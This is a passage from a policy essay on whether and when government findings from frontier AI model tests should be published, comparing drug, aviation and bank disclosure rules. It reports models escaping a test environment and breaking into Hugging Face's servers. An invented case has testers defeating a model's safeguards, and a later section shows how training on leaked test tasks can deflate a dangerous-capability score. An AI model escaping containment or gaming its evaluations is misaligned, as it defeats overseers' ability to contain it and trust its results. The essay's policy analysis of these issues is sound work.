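The government wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that it could not separate any part for release. The index contained no terms for GOLD EAGLE. The government cited the draft executive order as the record of the program's legal authority. The draft includes discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel.

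The case for withholding the framework looks weak. Exemption 1 covers only properly classified records, and an official acknowledged in August that this one was not classified. The government may have classified it since then. It may instead be protecting a few sensitive passages, but then it would normally have to release the rest. The seven pages very likely contain some material that officials could safely publish, since the executive order already describes the 30-day window and the trusted partners.

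Exemption 5 mainly protects internal advice given before a decision. A finished framework that officials have gone through with several companies is hard to describe as internal or preliminary. But the government also relies on the presidential communications privilege, which can cover final documents too. Its Exemption 3 claim rests on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information about cyber threats that companies share with the government. A testing program's rules don't obviously fit that description.

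The government has a stronger case for withholding the messages about trusted partners. It explained that the names come from confidential customer lists companies submitted. Companies customarily keep such lists private, which *Argus Leader* requires for withholding, and the 737 MAX ruling allows the government to withhold even its own words if they would reveal a company's information. These arguments protect the names but not the criteria officials used to choose the partners.

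Protect Democracy might also argue that the framework is secret law. FlyersRights failed with that argument because Boeing's test methods were not binding on anyone, and the government can make the same point about a framework it calls voluntary. The executive order expressly rules out compulsory licensing. But Mondaq points out that developers that decline to take part could face national security scrutiny and damage to their reputations, so participation may be close to compulsory in practice.

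Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions as of early November. None of the 30 records seems to contain a test result, so even if Protect Democracy wins, the public will learn how the government reviews models but not what it has found.

### The arguments over American secrecy

The main argument for secrecy is the risk of misuse. Attackers can learn which model to use from a report that it is unusually good at breaking into networks, and a published threshold might help a developer keep a model just below it. Both risks are real, but the government has not consistently withheld findings because of the first. Just before Kimi K3 became available for anyone to download, the government announced that the model's safeguards did not stop cyberattacks.

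One could defend publishing findings about closed models later than findings about open-weight models. A developer can fix a closed model after hearing privately about a weakness. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, nobody can recall it, and a public warning may be the only protection left. But this argument does not justify withholding findings about closed models permanently.

Critics come from both parties. Senator Budd, a Republican, accepted that the National Security Agency should help protect the country from dangerous models, but he asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", because researchers and companies build on its findings and need to know about security flaws in Chinese models. More than two dozen groups from the left and right called for the framework's release in September, according to Gold's *Left-right coalition seeks release of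 White House AI framework* (2026). CBS News (2026) reported the next day that the framework was still unpublished. Congressional Democrats were pressing for answers in October, according to Gold's *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026).

Protect Democracy also argues that secrecy hinders safety research. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 26, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the incident. METR and Redwood Research, two research organizations that OpenAI had invited to investigate, published their own analysis the same day, based on about 1,300 transcripts of the models' activity. Outside researchers can study both accounts, but they can't tell whether the government tests for this kind of failure.

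The example suggests that detailed findings can be published quickly. They appeared in about six weeks, whereas the NTSB's final report on the 787 battery took nearly two years. But OpenAI chose to publish and decided whom to invite. A developer with a more embarrassing incident might not publish anything or invite anyone, and a government tester could then be the only other source.

The Associated Press reported in November that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials. Some critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the center more attention and money. The center needs both, since it has no permanent leader and its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

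We have no evidence that anyone has altered a finding, but outsiders have little chance of noticing such a change when an agency publishes few of its findings. At the FDA, a statute provides a partial safeguard by barring managers from changing a finished scientific review. We know of no comparable protection for the center's staff.

Published findings also let Congress ask specific questions. In his August letter, Khanna quoted the finding about Kimi K3's safeguards and asked the Commerce Department how it would prevent attacks with future Chinese models. He and others outside the government could not ask such a specific question about the two models that Anthropic withdrew in June.

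### What the UK AI Security Institute publishes

The British institute also depends on developers for access to closed models, but it has continued to publish results for American models by name. The clearest example is its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and at first gave only to a limited group of organizations so that they could look for security flaws.

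*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (appsecadventures, 2026), a blog summary, reports that Mythos Preview solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking challenges. No model had succeeded at expert level before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the 32-step network attack later used to test Kimi K3, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

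The institute published these figures by May, before Anthropic publicly released a version of Mythos in June. Companies could see how quickly AI was improving at attacking networks and had some time to prepare. The US government reportedly halted publication amid concern about misuse of models such as Mythos, but the British institute had already told the public how capable Mythos was. The British figures would give an attacker little practical help, since they show how far the model got but not how.

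The institute, which calls itself AISI, also publishes results for named open-weight models. In July 2026 it reported on the cyber abilities of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It chose them because each was a candidate for the strongest open-weight model in cyber when it came out, and it announced that it would test Kimi K3 in the same way. Readers can more easily notice if the institute leaves a model out because it explains how it selects them.

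The British approach still depends on developers' goodwill, because a developer that dislikes a report can refuse access next time. All the examples above concern cyberattacks, where publishing a score can be fairly harmless, but findings about biological weapons may need more redaction. Results that favour a developer or confirm what people expect are also easier to publish than a serious failure.

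People can request unpublished findings under Britain's Freedom of Information Act. Officials may withhold information that is commercially sensitive, or whose release would endanger national security, only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. American law has no such balancing test for Exemption 4, as *Seife* illustrates. But British law gives stronger protection to information that a company has supplied in confidence, and a developer could argue that this covers much of what testers learn from private access.

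### What the European Union keeps confidential

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. These developers must evaluate their models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand documents and, if these are not enough, evaluate a model itself. British and American testers, by contrast, rely on developers to cooperate voluntarily.

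The law requires much less disclosure to the public. Article 78 requires the Commission and national authorities to protect the confidential business information and trade secrets they obtain, including source code, and other articles extend this protection to the documents that model developers submit. Article 78 doesn't prevent the Commission from publishing its own conclusions in general terms, but the Act has no equivalent of the EU's rule on publishing refusals to approve drugs.

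A code of practice, completed in July 2025, sets out in more detail how developers can meet their duties. A developer that signs it sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk, describing the risks, the test results and the safeguards. The developer also publishes a summary if this is necessary to assess or reduce those risks, but the summary gives only a high-level description of the results. The developer may leave out anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

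As with a system card, the developer writes the published summary and can redact it. But officials have the full report, so they can compare the two and could challenge a misleading summary, though the public might not hear about the disagreement. EMA, by contrast, publishes its own assessment of a medicine and makes the final decision on what to remove.

A researcher could ask the Commission for a model report under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's law on access to documents. The PTC and MSD rulings would help if officials wanted to release it, but not much if they refused. EU courts have accepted that the files of some open investigations can be presumed confidential, so a request made while the Commission was still examining a model would probably fail.

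## Applying each disclosure rule to a frontier AI finding

Drug, aviation and bank regulators give very different answers to the five questions about disclosure, and they wrote their rules for products that behave quite unlike AI models.

| | What is public? | When? | Whose words? | Who decides redactions? | What happens to bad findings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA rejection letters | The decision and the reasons | Promptly, when releases are running | The FDA's | The FDA, without warning the company | Public, but releases seem to have stopped in November 2026 |
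| FDA committee briefings | The FDA's analysis and the company's case | At least two business days before the meeting | Both | The FDA, though the company can object and sue | Public before the decision, if the FDA calls a meeting |
| FDA approval packages | Staff reviews and disagreements | Within 30 days of approval, for new active ingredients | The FDA's | The FDA | Public for approved drugs only |
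| European Medicines Agency (EMA) | The decision, the analysis and many trial reports | Summary within days, the rest after the final decision | EMA's, plus the company's trial reports | EMA, after the company comments | Public, usually even if the company withdraws |
| FAA aircraft certification | Special safety rules and the design's main details | Rules often years before approval | The FAA's | The FAA, after consulting the manufacturer | Mostly private unless there is an accident |
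| Bank stress tests | Each bank's results and, since 2025, the full models | Every year | The Federal Reserve's | The Federal Reserve, which must publish results | Public, with the bank's name |
| Bank examinations | Formal enforcement orders | After the order | The regulator's | The regulator | Usually secret |
| CAISI's AI tests | Reports, recently on Chinese models | No set time | CAISI's | Officials; developers' rights are unclear | Public for some Chinese models, rarely for American ones |
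| UK AI Security Institute | Scores for some named models | No set time | The institute's | Officials; developers' rights are unclear | Public if the institute chooses |

### An invented finding

The following case is invented. On June 1 a government team finishes testing a closed model that its developer plans to release on June 29. In a simulated attack on a company's network, the model completes 26 of 32 steps on average. Its safeguards are meant to make it refuse the task, but a tester gets around them in three hours. The team reports both results to the developer and advises it to delay the release.

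The finding has four parts that officials could publish separately:

- the verdict, which is the advice to delay;
- the severity, meaning the 26 steps and the three hours;
- the test method, such as how the team built the network and how many attempts the model had;
- the bypass detail, meaning the prompts that defeated the safeguards.

The developer can ignore this advice, but if we treat it as a refusal and borrow only the publication rules, the first three parts would become public at these times:

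| Rules applied | Verdict | Severity | Test method |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA rejection letters, if releases are running | Early June | Early June | Mostly in early June |
| FDA committee briefings | None yet, but outside experts would vote at the meeting | Two business days before the meeting | Two business days before the meeting |
| FDA approval packages | By July 29, if officials approve the model on June 29 | By July 29 | By July 29 |
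| EMA | Within days | Main reasons within days | About two weeks after the final decision |
| FAA aircraft certification | Private | Private | The requirement in advance, but not the tests |
| Bank stress tests | On the yearly publication date | On the yearly publication date | Before the test |
| Bank examinations | Secret | Secret | The general rating scale only |

Publishing rejection letters would be among the fastest approaches, since the FDA leaves most of its statistical criticism in them. But while releases are paused, the public would depend on the developer's own announcement. If the developer behaved like the drug companies in Lurie's study, it would mention about one in seven of the testers' points.

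An advisory committee would give outsiders the most detail before a decision, but the FDA's timetable is too slow here. The FDA tells a company about a meeting 55 business days ahead, so if officials started on June 1, the committee would meet in mid-August, seven weeks after the June 29 release. Officials could shorten the process by giving the developer less time to object to what they publish.

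Under the rules for approval packages, the public might not learn about the advice until a month after customers started using the model. The package would at least have to describe critical disagreements and how officials settled them. If the developer dropped the model, the public would get no package.

EMA's rules deal better with a model that its developer withdraws from review. EMA's practice would be to publish a summary and, within three months, the last report its committee had adopted. Under aviation rules, the public would see something much earlier, perhaps a requirement that the model refuse to attack computer networks, but the evidence would stay private unless an accident led to an investigation.

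Under the rules for bank stress tests, the regulator would publish all developers' results on the same day each year. This would make the results easier to compare, but a model released just after that day could be in use for almost a year before its result appeared. Under the rules for bank examinations, the developer would not be allowed to tell its customers about the finding.

The bypass detail is a problem under all these rules because regulators designed their redactions mainly to protect companies. In the example, government testers wrote the prompts, so under the 1969 hearing aid ruling, Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) would probably not cover them. The most dangerous part of the finding would then have the weakest commercial protection. The developer could argue that the prompts reveal how its safeguards work, and the 737 MAX ruling might support that argument.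 If the argument failed, officials would have to classify the prompts under Exemption 1 or find a secrecy statute that covers them.

### Developers can walk away

Unlike a drug company, the developer in the example could decline to submit its next model, and the testers would lose their early warning about it. As long as testing is voluntary, the testers could lose access if they followed the FDA's and EMA's practice of naming the company and publishing the reasons for a refusal. The EMA's rule on withdrawals doesn't solve this, because it covers only companies that withdraw after applying.

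Testing without permission is more robust, and CAISI already does it with open-weight models. Officials could test a closed model in a similar way by paying for access on the day of release. They would learn whether the safeguards hold, but not everything the model can do without them.

Officials could also publish a list of the AI models they have tested, like EMA's monthly list of medicines under review. Even without results, it would show which developers had not taken part. If most developers let testers publish, customers would wonder about one that refused. Bank regulators try to prevent this kind of suspicion about silent firms, but for AI it could be useful pressure, although a developer with no close rival might not care.

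Testing may not stay voluntary for long. The European Commission has been able to enforce its testing powers since August 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. It also describes three bills in Congress that would set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. A developer that needed the government's permission would have much the same reason to cooperate as a drug company.

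### Details that help attackers

Readers can do little harm with an FDA rejection letter, but anyone with access to the model could use the bypass prompts to try to attack a network. A rule that protects only commercial secrets is therefore inadequate here.

Bank supervisors have more experience with findings that can do damage when published. When they named weak banks in 2009, the Treasury had promised capital to the banks, and the Federal Reserve delays naming discount window borrowers. Testers could adapt both methods by announcing a weakness together with its remedy and withholding the sensitive details until they are less dangerous. Security researchers commonly handle software flaws this way. They report a flaw privately to the software's maker, then publish the details once a fix is available or after a set period, often 90 days.

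A fixed period might suit AI less well, because a developer can block one set of prompts and find that a slightly different set still works. A bypass may also work on other companies' models, including some already on sale, so officials would need to warn those companies before telling the public. Everyone is safer if rival AI developers repair the same weakness, which reverses the usual argument about competition, where a drug company may lose money if its rivals learn from a failed trial.

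The severity figures are much less sensitive. On June 1 only the developer and the testers can use the model, and an attacker can't do much with the number 26. The figure might encourage someone to try to steal the model, but the developer would probably advertise the model's abilities at release anyway.

### Models that change after testing

Suppose the developer repairs the safeguards by June 20 and releases the model on time. A report that officials published on June 1 would then describe a version that no customer could use.

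The EMA responded to the rivastigmine case by updating its summaries rather than delaying them. This would work for AI if each report named the model version and the date, and if officials tested the repaired model and added the result. The Federal Reserve similarly tests each bank's balance sheet as of a stated date, so readers know the bank may have changed since.

The FDA's practice of writing one letter per application fits frontier AI less well. A drug's chemical formula stays the same while the FDA reviews it, and the company must apply again after a rejection. An AI developer may change its safeguards several times during a four-week test. Officials might not have time to write a full report on each version, so they would need a shorter format for later ones.

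The more serious risk is that a model becomes more dangerous after it passes testing, much as Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development. AI testers could copy the FAA's proposed three-day deadline for reporting significant changes, but they would have to define "significant". A developer may make a model more capable of attacks by connecting it to new tools, without retraining it.

### Tests that developers can train on

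An AI developer that obtains the test questions can improve its result without making the model any safer. In a test of dangerous abilities, where the developer wants a low score, it could train the model to refuse exactly those tasks. By contrast, a drug company that knows which symptoms a trial will measure still has to make patients better, and Boeing still had to build a 787 battery that didn't burn, even though it could read the battery rules years in advance.

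Suppose a test has 40 tasks and the model can complete 24 of them, or 60%. Ten tasks leak to the developer, including six that the model can complete, and the developer trains the model to refuse all ten. The score falls to 18 out of 40, or 45%, but the model can still complete 18 of the 30 tasks that didn't leak, or 60%. Testers could detect this by scoring the leaked and unleaked tasks separately, because the model would complete none of the leaked ones.

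Publishing trial protocols and aircraft requirements in advance is therefore a poor guide for AI test questions. The Federal Reserve's new approach to stress tests, which fixes the balance sheet date before the Fed reveals the scenario, is more useful. AI testers could likewise publish their questions once the developer has handed over a final version of the model. They would then need new questions for the next model, and building another 32-step network would probably take more work than writing another recession scenario.

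CAISI now avoids that problem by publishing its scoring formula and keeping some questions private. But as with the nail test on the 787 battery, outsiders can't check whether the private questions are any good. A few independent experts could inspect them under a duty of confidentiality, much like the panels the NTSB recommended for new aircraft technology.

### Advice without a decision

An FDA rejection letter and an EMA refusal both explain a formal decision. The testers in the example can only advise, so they have no decision to explain. Sometimes they may not even give advice, as in the joint American and British reports of 2024.

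The NTSB and the FDA's advisory committees also reach public conclusions that they cannot enforce. Testers could follow either example by publishing their advice next to the developer's reply.

Instead of giving a verdict, they could also compare the severity figures with a threshold, as the Federal Reserve compares each bank's lowest capital ratio with the 4.5% minimum. But someone would first have to decide how many steps of a network attack are too many.

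Exemption 5 covers memos within and between agencies, so it would not cover a letter advising the developer, although American officials might try to use it. They could more easily withhold their internal drafts.

### Proposals for reporting AI tests

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell examine whether governments could approve frontier models the way the FDA approves drugs. They see several areas of poor fit: the product is hard to define, the odds of possible harms are too uncertain to estimate, and responsibility for a model is spread over many companies. Their paper is about approval, but the difficulty of defining the product also affects disclosure, since readers need to know which version of a model a finding describes. Carpenter and Ezell think better test methods could reduce some of these difficulties.

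The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, was more optimistic about FDA-style oversight in 2023. It wanted regulators to examine safety evidence throughout a model's life instead of only before release. A publication rule for this kind of oversight would have to cover a series of findings, so it would be more like publishing yearly bank stress test results than publishing a single rejection letter.

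Other proposals concern what a report should contain. In *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), McCaslin and colleagues set out a standard and a three-page template for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, advocacy groups and AI companies. Under the standard, a developer explains what each test measured, how the testers ran it and how the results influenced decisions.

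A similar template for cyberattacks would suit the June finding well. The testers could state how many attempts the model had, what tools it could use and whether the network had defenders, without publishing the prompts. Readers could then judge how significant the figure of 26 steps is. But a template doesn't ensure that anyone publishes the result, and a developer could fill it in accurately for a weak test.

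Martino Lena (2026) addresses this weakness in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*. Developers have to decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, but they don't have to disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without telling developers which to make. It would help outsiders notice, for example, that one developer stopped trying to break its safeguards after three hours and another after three weeks.

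In a critique of a federal framework proposed by OpenAI, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raises the more basic objection that several of the main requirements, including tests for severe risks and comparable reports, rely on methods that do not yet exist. This makes neat comparisons between developers unlikely soon, but it is a weaker reason to publish nothing, since the FDA published its doubts about the MDMA trials even though it could not measure the problem.

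### What the FRONTIER Act would make public

The FRONTIER Act has some of the most detailed publication rules of any bill in Congress. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in the House in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists four other sponsors, two of them Democrats. According to Hashim and colleagues, one of those Democrats, Lori Trahan, has since issued a revised version, which Obernolte has not formally joined.

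The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its requirements increase with the developer's size. A "large" developer has had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion.

| What the developer would publish | Which developers | When |
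|---|---|---|
| Its framework for managing catastrophic risks | Large and very large | Within a year of the law passing, or 90 days after the developer qualifies, if later |
| The results of its catastrophic-risk assessments | All developers of frontier models | Before or at release |
| An outside audit of whether it follows its framework | Large and very large | Within 30 days of receiving it |
| A licensed verifier's assessment of whether its safeguards are adequate | Very large | Within 30 days of receiving it |

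In the invented case, the developer would have to publish the results of its risk assessments by June 29. That is faster than the joint government reports of 2024. The developer could not knowingly give a false impression of the results, though the bill excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

But the developer would write the report. The duty covers assessments "conducted pursuant to" the developer's own framework, so the developer would have to include the 26 steps only if that framework counted the government's test as one of its assessments. The bill doesn't list advice from officials among the report's contents, so the verdict could stay private.

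The FRONTIER Act handles the bypass detail better than the older rules do. A developer could redact information to protect public safety, national security or its "risk-prevention mechanisms", as well as trade secrets. It would have to describe and justify each redaction, keep the removed text for five years and send the full version to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Under Secretary could then see immediately whether the developer had removed too much.

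The Attorney General or a participating state attorney general could ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction in the verifier's assessment, and the Under Secretary would have 30 days to decide. The bill gives journalists and researchers no similar right. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the Secretary of Commerce would simply appoint the Under Secretary, who would become one of the most important AI regulators in the world. A political appointee would therefore settle the most sensitive disputes over disclosure.

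The bill would also exempt the verifiers' reports and supporting material from FOIA once they reach the Under Secretary. The provision looks like an Exemption 3 statute, so officials wouldn't have to show that disclosure would cause harm. A requester might still argue that it doesn't qualify, because a 2009 amendment requires new secrecy statutes to cite the specific paragraph of FOIA that contains Exemption 3, and the bill's July text cites only FOIA as a whole.

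The weakest part of the FRONTIER Act is that the public might not learn promptly when a favorable finding stops being valid. A verifier would assess each very large developer at least every six months. If it decided between assessments that an earlier favorable finding was no longer valid, it would have seven days to send a supplemental report to the Under Secretary and the developer. However, the duty to publish applies only to the regular assessments. The public might therefore wait six months for the next assessment and another 30 days for the developer to post it, while the outdated report stayed online. Extending the publication rule to supplemental reports would fix this, with redactions for anything still dangerous.

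Developers would also report serious incidents to the Under Secretary confidentially, normally within 72 hours. Starting in 2028, Congress and the President would get an annual report on these incidents with the details combined and the names removed. A company choosing an AI model needs to know which one failed, although bank supervisors could defend this kind of combined reporting as a way to avoid panic.

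The computing threshold could also leave a gap, because the Under Secretary may raise it but not lower it. If a developer trained an equally capable model with less computing power than the threshold, the bill would not require the developer to publish a report on it.

The bill does require reasons for the most drastic step. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but would have to write down the facts and the main reasons. The order would name the model, describe the danger and state the conditions for lifting the order. When the Commerce Department acted against two Anthropic models in June 2026, the public got no such explanation. A written finding makes it harder for officials to invent their reasons later, though it doesn't inform the public until someone publishes it.

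### The other bills

The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff announced on December 3, 2026, would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach". Independent organizations would do the testing. Without licensing, there is no formal refusal to explain, but a licensing system would produce a formal decision on each model. Congress could then require every refusal to be published with its reasons, as the EU did for medicines.

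The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them. The results would be the government's own, which would help a requester who relied on the hearing aid ruling. But the evaluators would also see much confidential material. Unless they wrote their conclusions in a separate document, their notes could become as hard to separate from that material as the FAA's working charts on the 737 MAX were.

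The bill's sponsors promise "increased transparency from frontier labs" in their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), but they don't say there which findings the public would see. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start.

One of the sponsors, Don Beyer, has drawn a similar line for another measure, which would have the Federal Trade Commission set disclosure requirements for the largest models. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* quotes him as saying that companies should not have to give away their "secret sauce", but that the public can have some insight into how they train and test models. That is close to the distinction in FOIA law between an airbag's performance and the process for making it. Beyer's approach would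 make the finding's severity and most of the test method public.

Another bill would write CAISI into law. A House committee approved it unanimously in June 2026, Roll Call reported, after a debate mostly about money. The bill would authorize $20 million a year, compared with up to $10 million in 2026. Obernolte proposed $100 million but withdrew the amendment. More funding could pay for staff to help with redactions, but the FDA's record suggests that an agency may still not publish unless a law requires it.

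Several bills use "transparency" to mean informing officials. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would "add transparency" to testing agreements by letting federal evaluators request a developer's internal figures on how much of its research is done by AI, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. The stated purpose of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) is to give Congress test data. Both bills would improve oversight, but customers and independent researchers could still know no more than they do now.

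State laws require more public disclosure in one respect. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds a growing consensus among state and international rules that developers should publish their safety frameworks, with examples from California and New York. A framework sets out what the developer promises to do, so it is more like an aircraft maker's certification plan than a regulator's finding. The public would still need test results to know whether the promised measures had worked.

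### Should the June finding be public before release?

The testers have good reason to keep the June finding private at first. Customers can't buy the model yet, so they have no decision to make. The developer has four weeks to repair the safeguards and may well follow the testers' advice. If the testers publish on June 1, the developer may refuse them access to its next model, which could be more dangerous. Keeping that access so they can warn the developer privately about every model might protect the public better than publishing a report on this one.

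This argument depends on the developer taking the warning seriously. Silicon Valley Bank failed with many of its examiners' findings still unresolved, and those examiners had far more power than AI testers do. The argument also becomes much weaker on June 29. If the developer releases the model unchanged, customers do have a decision to make, and other companies need to defend their networks.

Officials could link publication of a finding to the model's release. They would keep the finding private while the developer fixed the problem, and publish the verdict and severity on the day of release if the developer ignored the testers' advice. Developers would then have a reason to listen, and those that intended to cooperate would have little to fear from a test. But some developers would see this as a threat and decline to be tested. Testers might also give milder advice to avoid a public argument.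 If every developer cooperated, the public would never learn how often testers had found something serious, unless officials also published old findings after a delay.

One argument for publishing in early June is that nobody else can correct the developer's account. Early publication also gives other companies time to prepare, as the British results on Claude Mythos Preview did.

The most serious risk of publishing early is that the finding is wrong. If customers overreact to public estimates, as creditors do in Goldstein and Sapra's model, a developer could lose much of its business because of one mistaken report. AI testers often have little time, which makes mistakes more likely.

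Testers can reduce this risk by reporting how much the results varied between attempts and by letting the developer check the facts first, as EMA does with its summaries. If the developer had three business days for this check, officials could still publish the finding, with the developer's reply attached, more than three weeks before June 29.
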